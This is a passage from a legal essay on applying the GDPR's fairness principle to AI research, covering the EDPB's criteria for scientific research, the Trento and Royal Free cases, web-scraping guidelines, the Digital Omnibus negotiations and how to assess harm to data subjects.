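A better argument for leniency is that legislators already decided what is fair in research when they relaxed the GDPR's other rules for it. Kasirzadeh and Clifford provide some support for this, since they think a controller mostly achieves a fair balance by following the GDPR's specific rules. If the GDPR lets a laboratory refuse to erase someone's data, it would be odd to call the refusal unfair in itself.

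Even if the laboratory may keep the data, fairness still applies to how it uses them. In another of the EDPB's examples, an institute studies the history of an open-source program whose public record names its developers. One developer has changed his first name and asks the institute to delete an entry that shows the old one. The EDPB accepts that the institute may refuse, because the study has to reflect who contributed at each point. But the institute could keep the entry in its working data and leave the old name out of its published tables, which would spare the developer some distress with little effect on the study.

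The presumption of compatibility is also limited, because it concerns the relation between two purposes and does little to show what people could foresee. When people have given broad consent to an area of research, the EDPB advises asking them again if a later project would fall outside their reasonable expectations.

### What makes work genuinely scientific

A controller that wants to use the research provisions must be able to show that it is doing scientific research. Recital 159 of the GDPR favours a broad interpretation that includes technological development and privately funded work. The EDPB adds that the term must not stretch beyond its common meaning and that the work must be "genuinely scientific". It proposes six factors for deciding this:

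- Method: the team works systematically, as is usual in its field, and normally tests a hypothesis. Exploratory work may have a stated objective instead.
- Ethics: the team keeps to the ethical standards of its field, including respect for participants' autonomy, transparency, accountability and oversight.
- Verifiability: the team aims for results that others can verify, and its hypotheses, methods, data and conclusions are open to criticism. It shares its results, now or later, within legitimate limits such as trade secrets.
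- Independence: the researchers are free to choose their questions and methods and to publish. They have academic or scientific qualifications, or work under someone who does.
- Aim: the work is meant to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing, though it may also serve a commercial interest.
- Contribution: the work could add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways.

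Work that meets all six factors is presumed to be scientific research. If any are missing, the controller has to justify why the work still qualifies, and the case is stronger the more factors the work meets. The EDPB doesn't give the factors different weights or treat any of them as essential.

In one EDPB example, a start-up that develops generative AI wants to study bias in generative models. It applies for money from a foundation that requires established scientific methods, ethical review and public results. It forms a joint group with a university faculty, whose ethics board reviews the plan, and the partners publish a peer-reviewed paper. The EDPB concludes that the project is scientific research, even though the start-up may use the results commercially. The EDPB does not separately discuss whether the project contributes to knowledge, but a peer-reviewed paper on a recognised problem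 would normally be good evidence that it does.

The start-up is an easy case because outsiders supplied much of the evidence. The foundation set the method and required publication, and the university provided qualified researchers and an ethics board. A start-up that did the same study alone would have to produce that evidence itself, but it could still qualify, since the EDPB applies the factors to companies as well as universities.

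In the contrasting example, a retailer analyses its online customers' purchases, visits and returns to plan its marketing. Its own marketing staff do the work, nobody outside the company sees or reviews the results, and the only aim is commercial. The EDPB says this is not scientific research. The statistical technique does not affect that conclusion, so a retailer that used a large neural network to group its customers would not qualify either.

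### A harder case: the unpublished pretraining run

Pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage in building a language model, teaches the model to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Suppose a company pretrains a model on web pages that include personal data, keeps the data, code and findings secret, and then sells access to the model. Experienced scientists on its staff use techniques in pretraining that nobody has used at that scale before. The EDPB's two examples do not make clear whether this is research.

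The company would do well on method and contribution. It probably ran controlled experiments beforehand, and applying known techniques at a new scale can count as a novel application of existing knowledge. Its aim is debatable. A commercial interest would not count against it, but the company would need to show that it also set out to add to general knowledge. Its standing on ethics would depend on whether anyone reviewed the project against the standards of the field. Internal safety testing of the finished model is not such a review, because it seldom covers whether the people in the training data have been treated properly.

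The secrecy is the main obstacle, because outsiders cannot criticise methods and data they have never seen, and staff who may not publish lack part of the freedom that the EDPB expects of researchers. The EDPB accepts trade secrets as a reason to limit access. That is a fair reason to withhold some details from a paper, but hardly to publish no paper at all. Publishing the model's benchmark scores would help only a little, because they show how well the product performs but do not explain the company's methods.

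On these facts the company does not get the presumption, and it would probably struggle to show that the run was research. The result could change if it published a detailed account of the data and method, or planned from the start to do so. A separate published study of how training data affect memorisation may qualify as research even if the commercial run does not, and the company could then use the research rules for the data in that study. The EDPB accepts that a controller may collect data for several purposes at once, including research. Processing for the commercial purpose would still have to comply with the ordinary rules.

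A copyright case suggests that courts may be more generous. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court held that LAION, a German non-profit, had downloaded images for scientific research when it built a free dataset for training AI, even though commercial companies could also use the dataset. But the court was interpreting a copyright exception, LAION published the dataset, and a non-profit is a more sympathetic defendant than a company with a secret model.

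The EDPB accepts that running a research repository can itself be scientific research under the GDPR, and suggests that operators set rules on who may have access and for what kinds of projects. A speech dataset restricted to approved researchers fits this description much better than one that anyone can download for any purpose.

Failing the test does not make the pretraining run unlawful, but the company would have to follow the rules that apply to other controllers. If it reuses its own customers' data, it would need to test whether training is compatible with the original purpose. It would also have to answer objections without the research exception and carry out a balancing test in which the research purpose adds no weight. It would have to process the data fairly whether or not it passed the test.

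### Article 89 safeguards as the price of the relaxations

Article 89(1) requires anyone who processes personal data for scientific research to have appropriate safeguards for the people concerned, whatever the legal basis. According to the EDPB, researchers can rely on the GDPR's lighter rules for research only if they have these safeguards.

Data minimisation comes first, so the team should anonymise the data if it can still reach its aims that way. If it cannot, for example because it must follow the same people over time, it should pseudonymise the data. It may use directly identifying data only where this is strictly necessary and proportionate. The EDPB also warns against giving people the impression that their data will be anonymous when the data will only be pseudonymised. This mistake is common in consent forms and would also count as misleading under the fairness principle.

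For machine learning, these steps may not be enough. A researcher can replace the usernames in a set of forum posts, but anyone can find the authors by pasting a sentence into a search engine. Paragraph 170 of the draft lists further safeguards for such situations. The EDPB offers them as examples to choose from according to risk, and the most relevant to machine learning are these:

- Oversight: review boards, where appropriate with representatives of the data subjects, and advice or approval from an ethics committee.
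- Control: an online platform that tells participants about current and future projects, an unconditional right to object, and consent as an additional protection even where the legal basis is something else.
- Limits on use: contracts that stop recipients from using the data for other purposes, and a guarantee that the results will not be used to affect the participants.
- Technology: synthetic data, encryption that allows computation on protected data, and secure environments where researchers can work on the data without storing copies.
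- People: training, confidentiality duties, and penalties for trying to identify someone.
- Publication: anonymising or otherwise protecting personal data before releasing results.

A team that offers consent as an additional protection has to respect people's answers, even though it could legally have gone ahead without asking.

The list fits a controlled study better than the open release of a dataset. Once anyone can download a file, a secure environment no longer protects the people whose data it contains, and contractual limits are difficult to enforce. The EDPB says that publishing directly identifiable data is normally appropriate only in certain fields, such as political science research on public figures, or if the people concerned have agreed. A public benchmark of faces or voices would usually need the agreement of the people in it.

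The EDPB wants controllers to take safeguards into account in the balancing test, but says in a footnote that only measures going beyond what the GDPR already requires can reduce the risk for this purpose. Article 89 requires appropriate safeguards for all research, so it is unclear which would count as extra. A cautious team should assume that a compulsory DPIA will not count in its favour, and should record what else it has done.

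Researchers who choose safeguards properly also do much of their fairness assessment in the process. The EDPB asks them to look for adverse outcomes such as discrimination, stigmatisation and damage to reputation, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups, and to consider participants' relatives. For genetic research on isolated populations, it recommends an information campaign for the whole community.

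### Trento's cameras and microphones

Calling a project research does little by itself to protect it from enforcement. In January 2024 Italy's regulator, the Garante, fined the city of Trento €50,000 over two EU-funded projects that used AI to improve public safety, and ordered it to delete the data. The city had worked with a local research institute, the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, and other partners.

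In the first project, Marvel, the city collected video from its surveillance cameras and sound from street microphones to detect risky situations automatically. In the second, Protector, it used camera footage without sound, together with hostile messages and comments from social networks, to identify threats to places of worship. The Garante also looked at a third project, Precrisis, but the city had not yet processed any personal data for it.

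Trento argued that it was carrying out scientific research in the public interest and that it anonymised the data soon after collecting them. The Garante rejected the first argument because research was not among the city's institutional tasks and the city could not point to any law that justified the processing. The data included information about crimes and special categories such as religious belief, and the city had shared data with its project partners. The Garante also found that the anonymisation techniques left people at risk of identification, because blurring a face or changing a voice does not remove someone's clothing or what they say.

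The city also informed people poorly. For example, its notices did not properly explain that the microphones might record conversations in the street. Although the projects involved new technology and systematic monitoring of public places, the city could not show that it had carried out a DPIA before starting.

If the six factors had existed at the time, Trento's projects might have met several of them, since they had scientific partners, a research plan and outside funding. Meeting them would not have made the projects lawful, because a public authority cannot rely on legitimate interest when it performs its tasks, and it can rely on the public interest only if a law covers what it is doing. Many cities now run AI pilots with universities, and they should establish which law allows them to take part before asking whether the pilot is scientific.

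The Garante decided the case on legal basis, information, anonymisation and the missing DPIA, so the decision adds little on fairness as a separate duty. But the facts would have supported a finding of unfairness, because few people expect a street microphone to record their conversation for a research project.

### The fight over a legal definition

The GDPR does not define scientific research, so the EDPB had to assemble its factors from recitals, codes of conduct and other sources. EU law has given research special treatment for more than 30 years but with few formal definitions, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Mission without definition no more?*. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal contains a definition, which *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, describes as the first express one in the GDPR.

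*What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) quotes the proposed definition of scientific research, which would become Article 4(38) of the GDPR. The definition covers any research that can also support innovation, including technological development and demonstration. The research must contribute to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways, aim to increase society's general knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical standards of its field. It may also serve a commercial interest.

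These conditions match the EDPB's factors of ethics, aim and contribution, but omit the other three, which are method, verifiability and independence. That would make a large difference to the unpublished pretraining run, whose main weakness is secrecy. Under the Commission's text, the company could argue that it had applied existing knowledge in new ways, for the general good and in line with its field's ethics, and it would not have to publish anything. Courts might still read openness into the word "research", but the definition would not support that reading.

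In the European Parliament, two committees share the file. Their lead negotiators, known as rapporteurs, are Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative, and Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat. Their joint draft report of June 2026 left the Commission's definition largely unchanged, according to Wyber, but they have since tabled opposing versions:

- Salla follows the definition of research and development used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compiles research statistics. The OECD's manual counts work inside companies even when they keep the results to themselves, so a text that stayed close to it would probably not exclude a project for being secret.
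- Kaljurand removes the sentence on commercial interests and limits research to autonomous work in the public interest. Most commercial pretraining would fall outside this definition, and the EDPB's own example of the start-up might become harder to fit.

Other members want to mention AI explicitly. Some amendments confirm that developing, training, testing and validating AI systems can be scientific research if the general conditions are met. Others, which Wyber attributes to parties of the far left and far right, would exclude developing, training or optimising AI. A blanket exclusion would take the research rules away from a university that trains a small model to study bias, as well as from the company with the secret model. Including AI only where the general conditions are met is better targeted, but only as strict as those conditions.

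Others would delete the definition because they fear it would allow weaker protection. Wyber, writing from the standpoint of Knowledge Rights 21, a group that represents researchers, universities and libraries, replies that regulators and courts would then keep drawing the line case by case, leaving researchers with the uncertainty they already face. He also sees a conflict between excluding AI development and the Commission's efforts to attract AI researchers to Europe.

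Researchers' organisations want a definition of scientific research, but not quite the Commission's. Science Europe, an association of research funders and institutions, argues in its *Position Statement Digital Omnibus*, published on 27 November 2026, that the definition should depend on the nature and methods of the work rather than its expected contribution to innovation. It wants the text to cover basic, exploratory and reproducibility research while keeping high standards of method, ethics, openness and independence, which are close to the factors the Commission left out. Informatics Europe, which represents computer science departments, has asked for a "Reproducibility Mandate" for research exemptions because it thinks the proposal ignores the difficulty of replicating results in AI.

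The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, welcomed the research proposals in their joint opinion of February 2026 but recommended clarifying the definition of scientific research, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. There is also a risk of inconsistency because the package's proposed amendments to the GDPR and to the Data Act, a law on access to data, define scientific research differently, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's Digital Omnibus Means for Researchers*.

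### Where the negotiations stand

An early compromise text in the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped the definition of scientific research. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed that text. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Science Europe praised the position's progress on the definition, which suggests that the governments had restored one.

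The position also keeps the GDPR's current definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. A narrower definition would have taken some pseudonymised research datasets outside the GDPR, and so outside its fairness principle. The governments were more accommodating on AI. Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), describes their text as opening up personal data for AI training. That opening depends largely on a separate clause about legitimate interest.

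Parliament is further behind. The privacy organisation noyb examined over 1,000 proposed amendments on the GDPR and online privacy for its *Ranking*. Parliament still had no position on 25 October, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026), and it needs one before it can negotiate the final text with the Council. On 27 November Science Europe still described the negotiations as upcoming. Parliament approved simplified rules for the AI Act in June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), but that is a separate file and did not change the GDPR.

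Until the two institutions agree, researchers have to work with the existing GDPR, read with recital 159 and the EDPB's draft factors. A team that starts collecting data now would be unwise to design its project around the Commission's definition. If it follows the EDPB's stricter factors, it should also meet most of the definitions under discussion, except those in amendments that would exclude AI altogether.

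## Would people expect their data to be used to train or test models?

Under the EDPB's definition, processing is also unfair if it is unexpected or misleading, including when it is done for research. Processing is unexpected if people could not foresee it, and misleading if the controller led them to believe something false about it. A hospital that tests software on old X-rays without telling patients may surprise them, even if it never told them anything untrue. A voice app that promises to keep recordings on the phone but uploads them for training misleads its users, even those who suspected it would.

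### How regulators judge expectations

The test is what people can reasonably expect, so one person's surprise does not make processing unfair. Recital 47 of the GDPR links these expectations to people's relationship with the controller and to the time and context of collection. In Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, the EDPB added to these factors the source of the data and the source's privacy settings, whether the data were public, how the model might later be used, and whether people know that their data are online.

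A bank's customers can expect it to look for fraud in their transactions, and perhaps to build a model for that purpose. They would not expect it to pass the transactions to a language-model developer. People whose data is scraped usually have no relationship with the organisation using it. AI agents act on a user's behalf, but an agent that reads someone's inbox also handles messages from people who never chose to use it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission says it has been discussing agents and related model training with several global technology companies (*DPC statement on AI agents*, 2026).

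Context can affect how people expect their posts to be used, even when the posts are equally easy to find. Someone who describes her symptoms on a patients' forum is writing for other patients, while someone who publishes a programming tutorial is writing for anyone who needs it.

It is harder to decide when a person's expectations should be judged. Someone who started a blog in 2006 could not have foreseen today's language models, but a scraper may not copy the blog until 2026, when most people have heard of such models. Recital 47 refers to the time of collection, which favours the scraper but seems harsh on someone who has forgotten the blog exists.

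The most detailed official guidance on this is the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, a draft adopted for consultation on 7 July 2026. It accepts that people may now know that others can collect and reuse what they publish, but this does not mean they expect it in every situation, for every purpose and from every company. Whether the person is a child or a public figure also matters.

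### Royal Free and DeepMind

In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, found that the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust had broken the law by giving DeepMind, Google's AI company, the records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that alerts doctors when blood tests suggest acute kidney injury. The trust and DeepMind used the records to check that the app was safe before doctors relied on it. Streams applied a standard NHS formula and did not learn from the data, so this was a case of testing software rather than training a model.

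The trust argued that the tests counted as direct care. British hospital staff may normally share a patient's information without asking if they need it to treat that patient, on the assumption that the patient would agree. Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, who advises on patient confidentiality, disagreed. She thought the purpose of the transfer was to test the app, and that patients would not have expected the trust to share their records for that. Most of the 1.6 million patients had no kidney injury, and testing an app on their records did nothing for their own treatment.

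The ICO came to a similar conclusion about patients who had visited the emergency department in the previous five years, or had come in for a scan, and otherwise had little contact with the trust. They could expect other doctors to see their records, but not a technology company to receive them for testing a mobile app, however worthwhile the app. The trust had also told patients too little for them to object, and the ICO was not persuaded that the tests needed so many records.

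The ICO applied the Data Protection Act 1998, which already required fair and lawful processing, so the finding is a useful illustration but not a precedent under the GDPR. It imposed no fine. The trust undertook to establish a proper legal basis, assess the privacy risks and commission an audit. The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and concluded in 2018 that the trust's use of Streams was lawful by then. The firm also questioned whether patients' expectations were the right test for medical confidentiality, which it thought depended on the doctor's conscience. But confidentiality is a separate duty from data protection law, which explicitly refers to expectations.

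The ICO's successor, the Information Commission, published its expectations of generative AI developers in October 2026. Jameson found in *Mind the gap* that these expectations broadly match the EDPB's guidance but differ on documentation and special categories of data.

### Why a privacy notice may not be enough

The Royal Free told its patients too little, but even a controller that publishes a full notice can use data in ways people would not expect. Meta's terms described its personalised advertising, but in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) the Court of Justice held that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect the operator to use their data for such advertising without their consent. The EDPB similarly says of scraping that meeting the GDPR's information duties is not enough in itself to create an expectation, though what people were told may count. If it were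 enough, a company could make any use of data expected just by announcing it.

Few people read notices, either. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network, and 74% skipped its privacy policy. Almost all the students missed a clause in the terms that required them to hand over their first-born child. The participants had nothing at stake, but people outside the study probably don't read such documents closely.

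Notices carry more weight when they are prominent, specific and early enough for people to act on. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of adult users in Europe, after Meta had informed them and offered a way to object. The court found it easier to justify the use of posts made after Meta announced its plans in mid-2024. It doubted that people could have foreseen the training when they wrote older posts, but allowed Meta to use those as well, partly because users could object or make them private. The ruling was preliminary and came from one national court, but it suggests that an unmet expectation counts against the controller without necessarily deciding the case.

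Informing people is harder for a scraper, because they have no reason to visit its website. According to the EDPB, a developer that collects posts going back 20 years from sites that contain no direct identifiers need not contact the people who wrote them individually. The EDPB still requires a public notice in that case, and recommends a searchable list of the scraped domains, with dates. If the developer instead takes two years of discussions from a closed group of 5,000 people whose names and email addresses it can see, it should write to them. *Regulating the Irreversible* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a public notice of this kind as "in practice, read by no one". That is probably true of the notice as a whole, but a searchable list would at least let a forum's members or a journalist check whether the developer had used a particular site.

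### Information that misleads

Vague wording can mislead people as effectively as a false statement. In transparency guidelines later endorsed by the EDPB, its predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, listed as poor practice telling people that an organisation may use their data "for research purposes" or "to develop new services", because neither phrase makes clear what kind of research or service is meant. Both phrases are common in consent forms and app policies, and a company that relies on either to train a commercial model risks a complaint.

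Other statements are accurate when the controller makes them but become misleading later. A platform might promise users that nobody may train AI on their photos, then license the photos to a developer. A university might recruit volunteers for a study of regional accents and later put their recordings in a public benchmark for speech recognition. The research rules may treat the new purpose as compatible with the old one, but volunteers who were told about a study of accents would have good reason to feel deceived. Researchers can help prevent this by telling volunteers at the start that they may share the recordings, with whom, and whether the recordings will go into training or test sets.

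### What the draft says about scraping

The draft covers private organisations that collect data from outside sources to train or fine-tune generative AI. It does not cover universities that are public bodies, or companies that train on their own users' data. It has no separate section on fairness and discusses people's expectations mainly in the balancing test for legitimate interest. A public university that scrapes forum posts for a test set would therefore have to apply the draft's reasoning by analogy.

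The EDPB discusses several features of websites:

- Robots.txt and ai.txt are files in which a site's operator lists what automated crawlers should leave alone. Scrapers should exclude sites that clearly object in this way, as part of collecting no more data than necessary. If there is no such file, that does not amount to consent.
- CAPTCHAs are puzzles meant to keep automated visitors out, and the EDPB treats them in the same way.
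- Log-in walls are a reason to leave personal data out. The EDPB lists this among the extra safeguards that can help a scraper pass the balancing test, so it is not an outright ban.
- Public availability makes reuse easier to expect if the people concerned published the data themselves. It helps less with a public directory of names and addresses, or where a site gives a scraper more data than an ordinary visitor can see, such as timestamps.

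Two examples show how these features combine. In the first, a freely accessible platform has no rules against scraping and tells its users that others may scrape their content. The EDPB concludes that these users can reasonably expect developers to train AI on that content. In the second, the platform uses robots.txt and CAPTCHAs and states that it does not allow AI training on its users' data, so its users cannot reasonably expect such training.

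Both cases are easy because the platform has told its users whether to expect scraping. Many sites don't mention it. On those sites, the EDPB's rule of thumb about data that people publish themselves would favour the scraper, but it would not apply to a photo of them that a friend posted.

The EDPB also fears a "chilling effect", in which people who feel watched may censor themselves, particularly if a model connected to a search tool could identify anonymous writers. The draft cites no evidence that AI training has this effect. There is some evidence from other kinds of surveillance. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government. But reading about terrorism when intelligence agencies may be watching is rather different from posting on a hobby forum that a developer may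 scrape. The concern is more convincing for people with a specific reason to stay anonymous, such as members of a support group for victims of domestic violence.

### Criticism from both sides

In *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, Sally-Anne Hinfey (2026), chief legal officer of Zyte, which sells scraping tools, objects to the role of robots.txt. She points out that the platform sets the file and its users have no control over it. Someone may post publicly to reach as many readers as possible, and the platform may then block crawlers for its own commercial reasons. She argues that if the absence of a file is not consent, its presence cannot be a prohibition.

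The argument about control is strong, but the symmetry does not hold, because consent requires a clear act by the person concerned, while an expectation only requires that the person could foresee the use. Silence therefore cannot supply consent, but a platform's published refusal can make the use harder to foresee. The draft also limits the point to people who know about the restrictions. Hardly anyone looks at robots.txt, so the file alone is weak evidence of what people expect, and a plain statement to users is much stronger evidence. Data minimisation is the EDPB's better ground for respecting robots.txt, because it does not depend on what users know.

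Hinfey also warns that large platforms could shut out competitors by editing a text file while training on the same data themselves. The draft leaves that imbalance in place because it excludes an organisation's own data, although the platform must still process that data fairly. Wouter Seinen of the law firm Pinsent Masons thinks the draft benefits platforms that want to prevent unauthorised training on their users' content.

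The Electronic Privacy Information Center in Washington told the EDPB to say more firmly when scraping for AI training is illegal, which in the Center's view is "nearly always". It also objected that the draft leaves out data brokers that scrape for several purposes and sell the results. This omission matters because, although the draft covers developers that buy ready-made datasets, its advice on choosing sources is of little use to them when the seller has already chosen the sources. The broker still has to comply with the GDPR.

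The consultation closed on 30 October 2026. In mid-November the EDPB still listed only the first version, and the law firm Reed Smith did not expect a final one before the end of the year. Until there is a final version, a developer that ignores robots.txt is not breaking a settled rule, but would be wise to record its reasons.

### What people say when asked

The best-known survey on research with social media, *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (2018), predates the current wave of AI. Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes questioned 268 Twitter users. About 61% had not known that researchers sometimes use public tweets, and about 65% thought researchers should need permission to use them. The answers depended heavily on the circumstances. Roughly a quarter felt uncomfortable about a study using one of their tweets, compared with about half for their entire Twitter history.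 The sample was small and mostly came from an online marketplace for paid tasks, so the percentages may not apply to Twitter users in general.

In 2021, Sarah Gilbert, Jessica Vitak and Katie Shilton showed American Facebook users short descriptions of hypothetical studies and varied the details. Users' comfort with a study depended on the researchers' field, the type of content, the purpose, and whether people knew about the data collection. A team therefore cannot justify a training project on the grounds that users of the same platform accepted a public health study.

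In 2025, noyb commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany, and only 7% wanted Meta to use their data to train AI. noyb was campaigning against that training, and the figure measures what people want rather than what they expect. A 2023 Pew Research Center survey came closer to measuring expectations. Among American adults who had heard of AI, about 80% thought that companies' use of it would lead to people's information being used in ways they had not originally intended. Read literally, that would mean most of them expect misuse. This is a good reason to insist that expectations be "reasonable", because otherwise companies would gain more freedom as the public trusted them less.

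### Asking the people concerned

A research team can find out what people expect by consulting groups that represent them. The EDPB recommends this in two situations in its draft guidelines on scientific research. A controller that relies on broad consent should, where possible, consult such groups when it checks whether a new project matches people's expectations (paragraph 46). A controller that relies on legitimate interest may consult organisations that represent the relevant categories of people to find out what they expect (paragraph 62). Article 35(9) of the GDPR already requires controllers to seek the views of data subjects or their representatives, where appropriate, when they carry out a DPIA.

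A patients' association is an obvious group to consult about a study of diabetes records. A team that wants to train a model on a support forum could ask its moderators and some of its members, although moderators may be more relaxed about research than the people who write the most personal posts. Nobody can speak for everyone whose words appear in a crawl of the whole web. Consultation therefore works best for projects with a limited number of sources, which can also most easily inform people directly.

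The EDPB describes a private institute that studies how heavy use of social media affects young adults' mental health, using profiles that people have actively chosen to make public. The institute replaces names with codes, informs the users through the platform and lets them object. Some will probably opt out, which may skew the sample, but the institute also learns how many users mind their data being used.

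## When is harm to data subjects unjustified?

People can be harmed by a use of their data that they expected. Patients who know that their hospital trains software on its records can lose friends or jobs if the records leak. Under the EDPB's definition, such harm makes processing unfair only if the harm is unjustified.

The GDPR does not define detriment, and the EDPB has not laid down a procedure for judging it. A research team can build one from the EDPB's definition, its draft guidelines on scientific research and its Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. Suppose a university wants to train a model on 50,000 hospital records to predict which patients will need to be readmitted. It could take five steps:

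1. Name the detriment. The records could leak, or an insurer could use the finished model to turn people away.
2. Say who bears it. A leak hurts the patients in the dataset, especially those with unusual illnesses. The insurer's refusals hurt its applicants.
3. Ask whether the research needs whatever causes the harm. The model may need diagnoses and admission dates, but not names.
4. Ask how far safeguards reduce the harm, for example by keeping the records in a secure environment.
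5. Decide whether the remaining harm is proportionate to what the research is likely to achieve.

The value of the research can excuse a harm only if the team could not have avoided the harm without giving up its aim. In that case, the value matters a great deal in deciding whether the harm is justified.

In its guidance on fairness, the UK regulator similarly tells organisations not to use personal data in ways that have "unjustified adverse effects" on people, so it too allows for justified harm. UK legislation also limits the harm that research may cause. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, research likely to cause a data subject substantial damage or distress did not count as having appropriate safeguards, and a 2025 reform kept that rule. The GDPR has no such limit, so a controller in the EU may in principle try to justify even severe harm to a few participants.

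### What counts as a detriment

Recital 75 of the GDPR lists kinds of damage that processing can cause, including discrimination, identity theft, financial loss, damage to reputation, the reversal of pseudonymisation, and the loss of confidentiality of data protected by professional secrecy. In paragraph 153 of its research draft, the EDPB adds exclusion and stigmatisation. In the hospital project, a leaked psychiatric diagnosis would be a loss of confidentiality. A clinic that avoided patients whom the model marked as likely to return would be excluding them. A paper that named a district as a centre of drug-related admissions could stigmatise everyone who lives there.

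Some data outside the special categories are also dangerous. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) says that using financial or location data in AI models may seriously affect people. The research draft identifies other circumstances that raise the risk, such as combining datasets, keeping data after a project ends, and involving participants who are at a disadvantage in relation to the controller.

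Researchers who discover that a participant has an untreated illness may also harm that person's health by saying nothing, but telling someone who did not want to know may cause lasting distress. The EDPB advises medical researchers to consider how they will inform people of such findings while respecting the wishes of those who prefer not to know. This is much easier if researchers ask participants about their wishes at the start.

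Recital 75 also mentions people who can no longer control their data. It makes more sense to treat this loss of control as a detriment whose weight depends on the data than as a serious harm in itself, which would make nearly every scraped dataset seriously detrimental. Losing control over an account of a miscarriage, for example, is much more serious than losing control over a recipe posted under one's own name.

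### Does the research need the data?

To assess necessity, the EDPB asks whether the processing allows the controller to achieve its purpose and whether there is a less intrusive way to achieve it. If the controller could achieve the purpose with a model that involves no personal data, processing personal data is unnecessary. The amount of data matters too, so the university would have to explain why it needs 50,000 records when 10,000 might be enough.

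The decision is harder when the alternative works slightly less well. Suppose the readmission model is right 80% of the time when trained on real records and 78% when trained on synthetic records, which a program generates to resemble real ones. The EDPB asks whether an alternative would achieve the purpose "just as effectively", which favours the real records. But in a footnote it quotes an adviser to the Court of Justice, Advocate General Poiares Maduro, who argued in *Huber* (2008) that an alternative only has to "perform adequately". On that view, the synthetic records might be good enough.

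In *Huber*, a case about Germany's central register of foreign nationals, the Court was less strict than its Advocate General and accepted that a central register could be necessary if it allowed the authorities to apply the law more effectively. A researcher can therefore defend using personal data to gain two percentage points of accuracy, provided the gain matters to the purpose. It may matter in a tool that decides who gets a follow-up visit, but hardly in a demonstration that a new training method works.

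### What an average hides

Suppose the university judges the chance that the 50,000 records will leak during the project to be 1%. Names have been removed, but someone with the file could still identify 2% of the patients from their ages, dates and diagnoses, and 20% of the 400 patients with a rare condition. All these numbers are invented.

| Group | Records | Identifiable after a leak | Expected re-identifications | Risk for each person |
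|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 50,000 | 1,000 (2%) | 10 | 0.02% |
| Patients with the rare condition | 400 | 80 (20%) | 0.8 | 0.2% |
| Everyone else | 49,600 | 920 (about 1.9%) | 9.2 | About 0.019% |

The expected number of re-identifications is the number of identifiable people multiplied by the chance of a leak, so for the whole dataset it is 1,000 × 1% = 10. An assessment that reported only this figure, or the average risk of 0.02%, would not show that patients with the rare condition face ten times the average risk. They make up 0.8% of the records and 8% of the expected re-identifications. The chance of a leak is usually unknown, but the tenfold difference does not depend on it, because the same chance applies to both groups.

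The figure of ten is also misleading as a forecast, because there is a 99% chance that nobody is identified and a 1% chance that about 1,000 people are identified at once. If the university published the file, the chance of exposure would rise from 1% to 100%, and anyone who tried could identify one in five patients with the rare condition.

Deleting the 400 records would reduce the expected total only from 10 to 9.2, but it would protect the people most at risk. However, the model would then learn nothing about their condition. It might be better to store their records separately, in an environment with a 0.1% chance of a leak. Their individual risk would fall to 0.02%, the same as the original average, and the university would keep the data.

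Under the EDPB's test, an AI model is anonymous only if the risk of extraction is insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average risk is not enough. In 2022, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini and colleagues similarly argued that tests of whether an attacker can tell whose data was in a training set should not rely on average success, because an attack can fail on most people and still identify a few with near certainty.

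Differential privacy, a method that adds random noise during training, gives each person the same mathematical guarantee. At a common setting (ε = 1), including or leaving out one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7. However, Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in 2019 that the method reduced accuracy most for groups with few examples, so protecting the 400 patients from exposure might give them a worse model.

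### The balancing test for AI models

The final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interest, adopted on 10 November, sets out three steps: identify a legitimate interest, show that the processing is necessary, and weigh the interest against those of the data subjects. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Opinion 28/2024 of the EDPB gives two examples of such interests: developing a chatbot to assist users and developing a system to detect fraud.

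A public university that relies on a task in the public interest does not have to carry out the balancing test. It must still ask whether it is harming people unjustifiably, because fairness applies whatever the legal basis.

On the data subjects' side, the EDPB considers their financial interests, their interest in controlling their data, and their rights to privacy, free expression, work and non-discrimination. It assesses the severity of harm by the volume of data, the number of people, whether they are children or otherwise vulnerable, and their relationship with the controller. The likelihood of harm also matters. The controller can also count benefits to the data subjects. For example, patients are in a better position when their records improve care at their own hospital than when the records improve a product they will never use.

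A controller that fails the balancing test can add mitigating measures and weigh the interests again. As with research safeguards, only measures beyond what the GDPR requires count, so removing unnecessary names does not. The EDPB's list of possible measures is neither complete nor compulsory. The table gives some of them, with a weakness of each.

| Measure | What it reduces | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
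| Replace names and email addresses with invented ones | The risk that a model reveals who someone is | The rest of a text may still identify its author |
| Wait between collecting the data and training | The risk that people object too late | Helps only those who know about the collection |
| Offer an unconditional opt-out before processing | Loss of control | May make the data less representative |
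| Erase data on request even where the GDPR does not require it | Continued exposure | A trained model may still retain the data |
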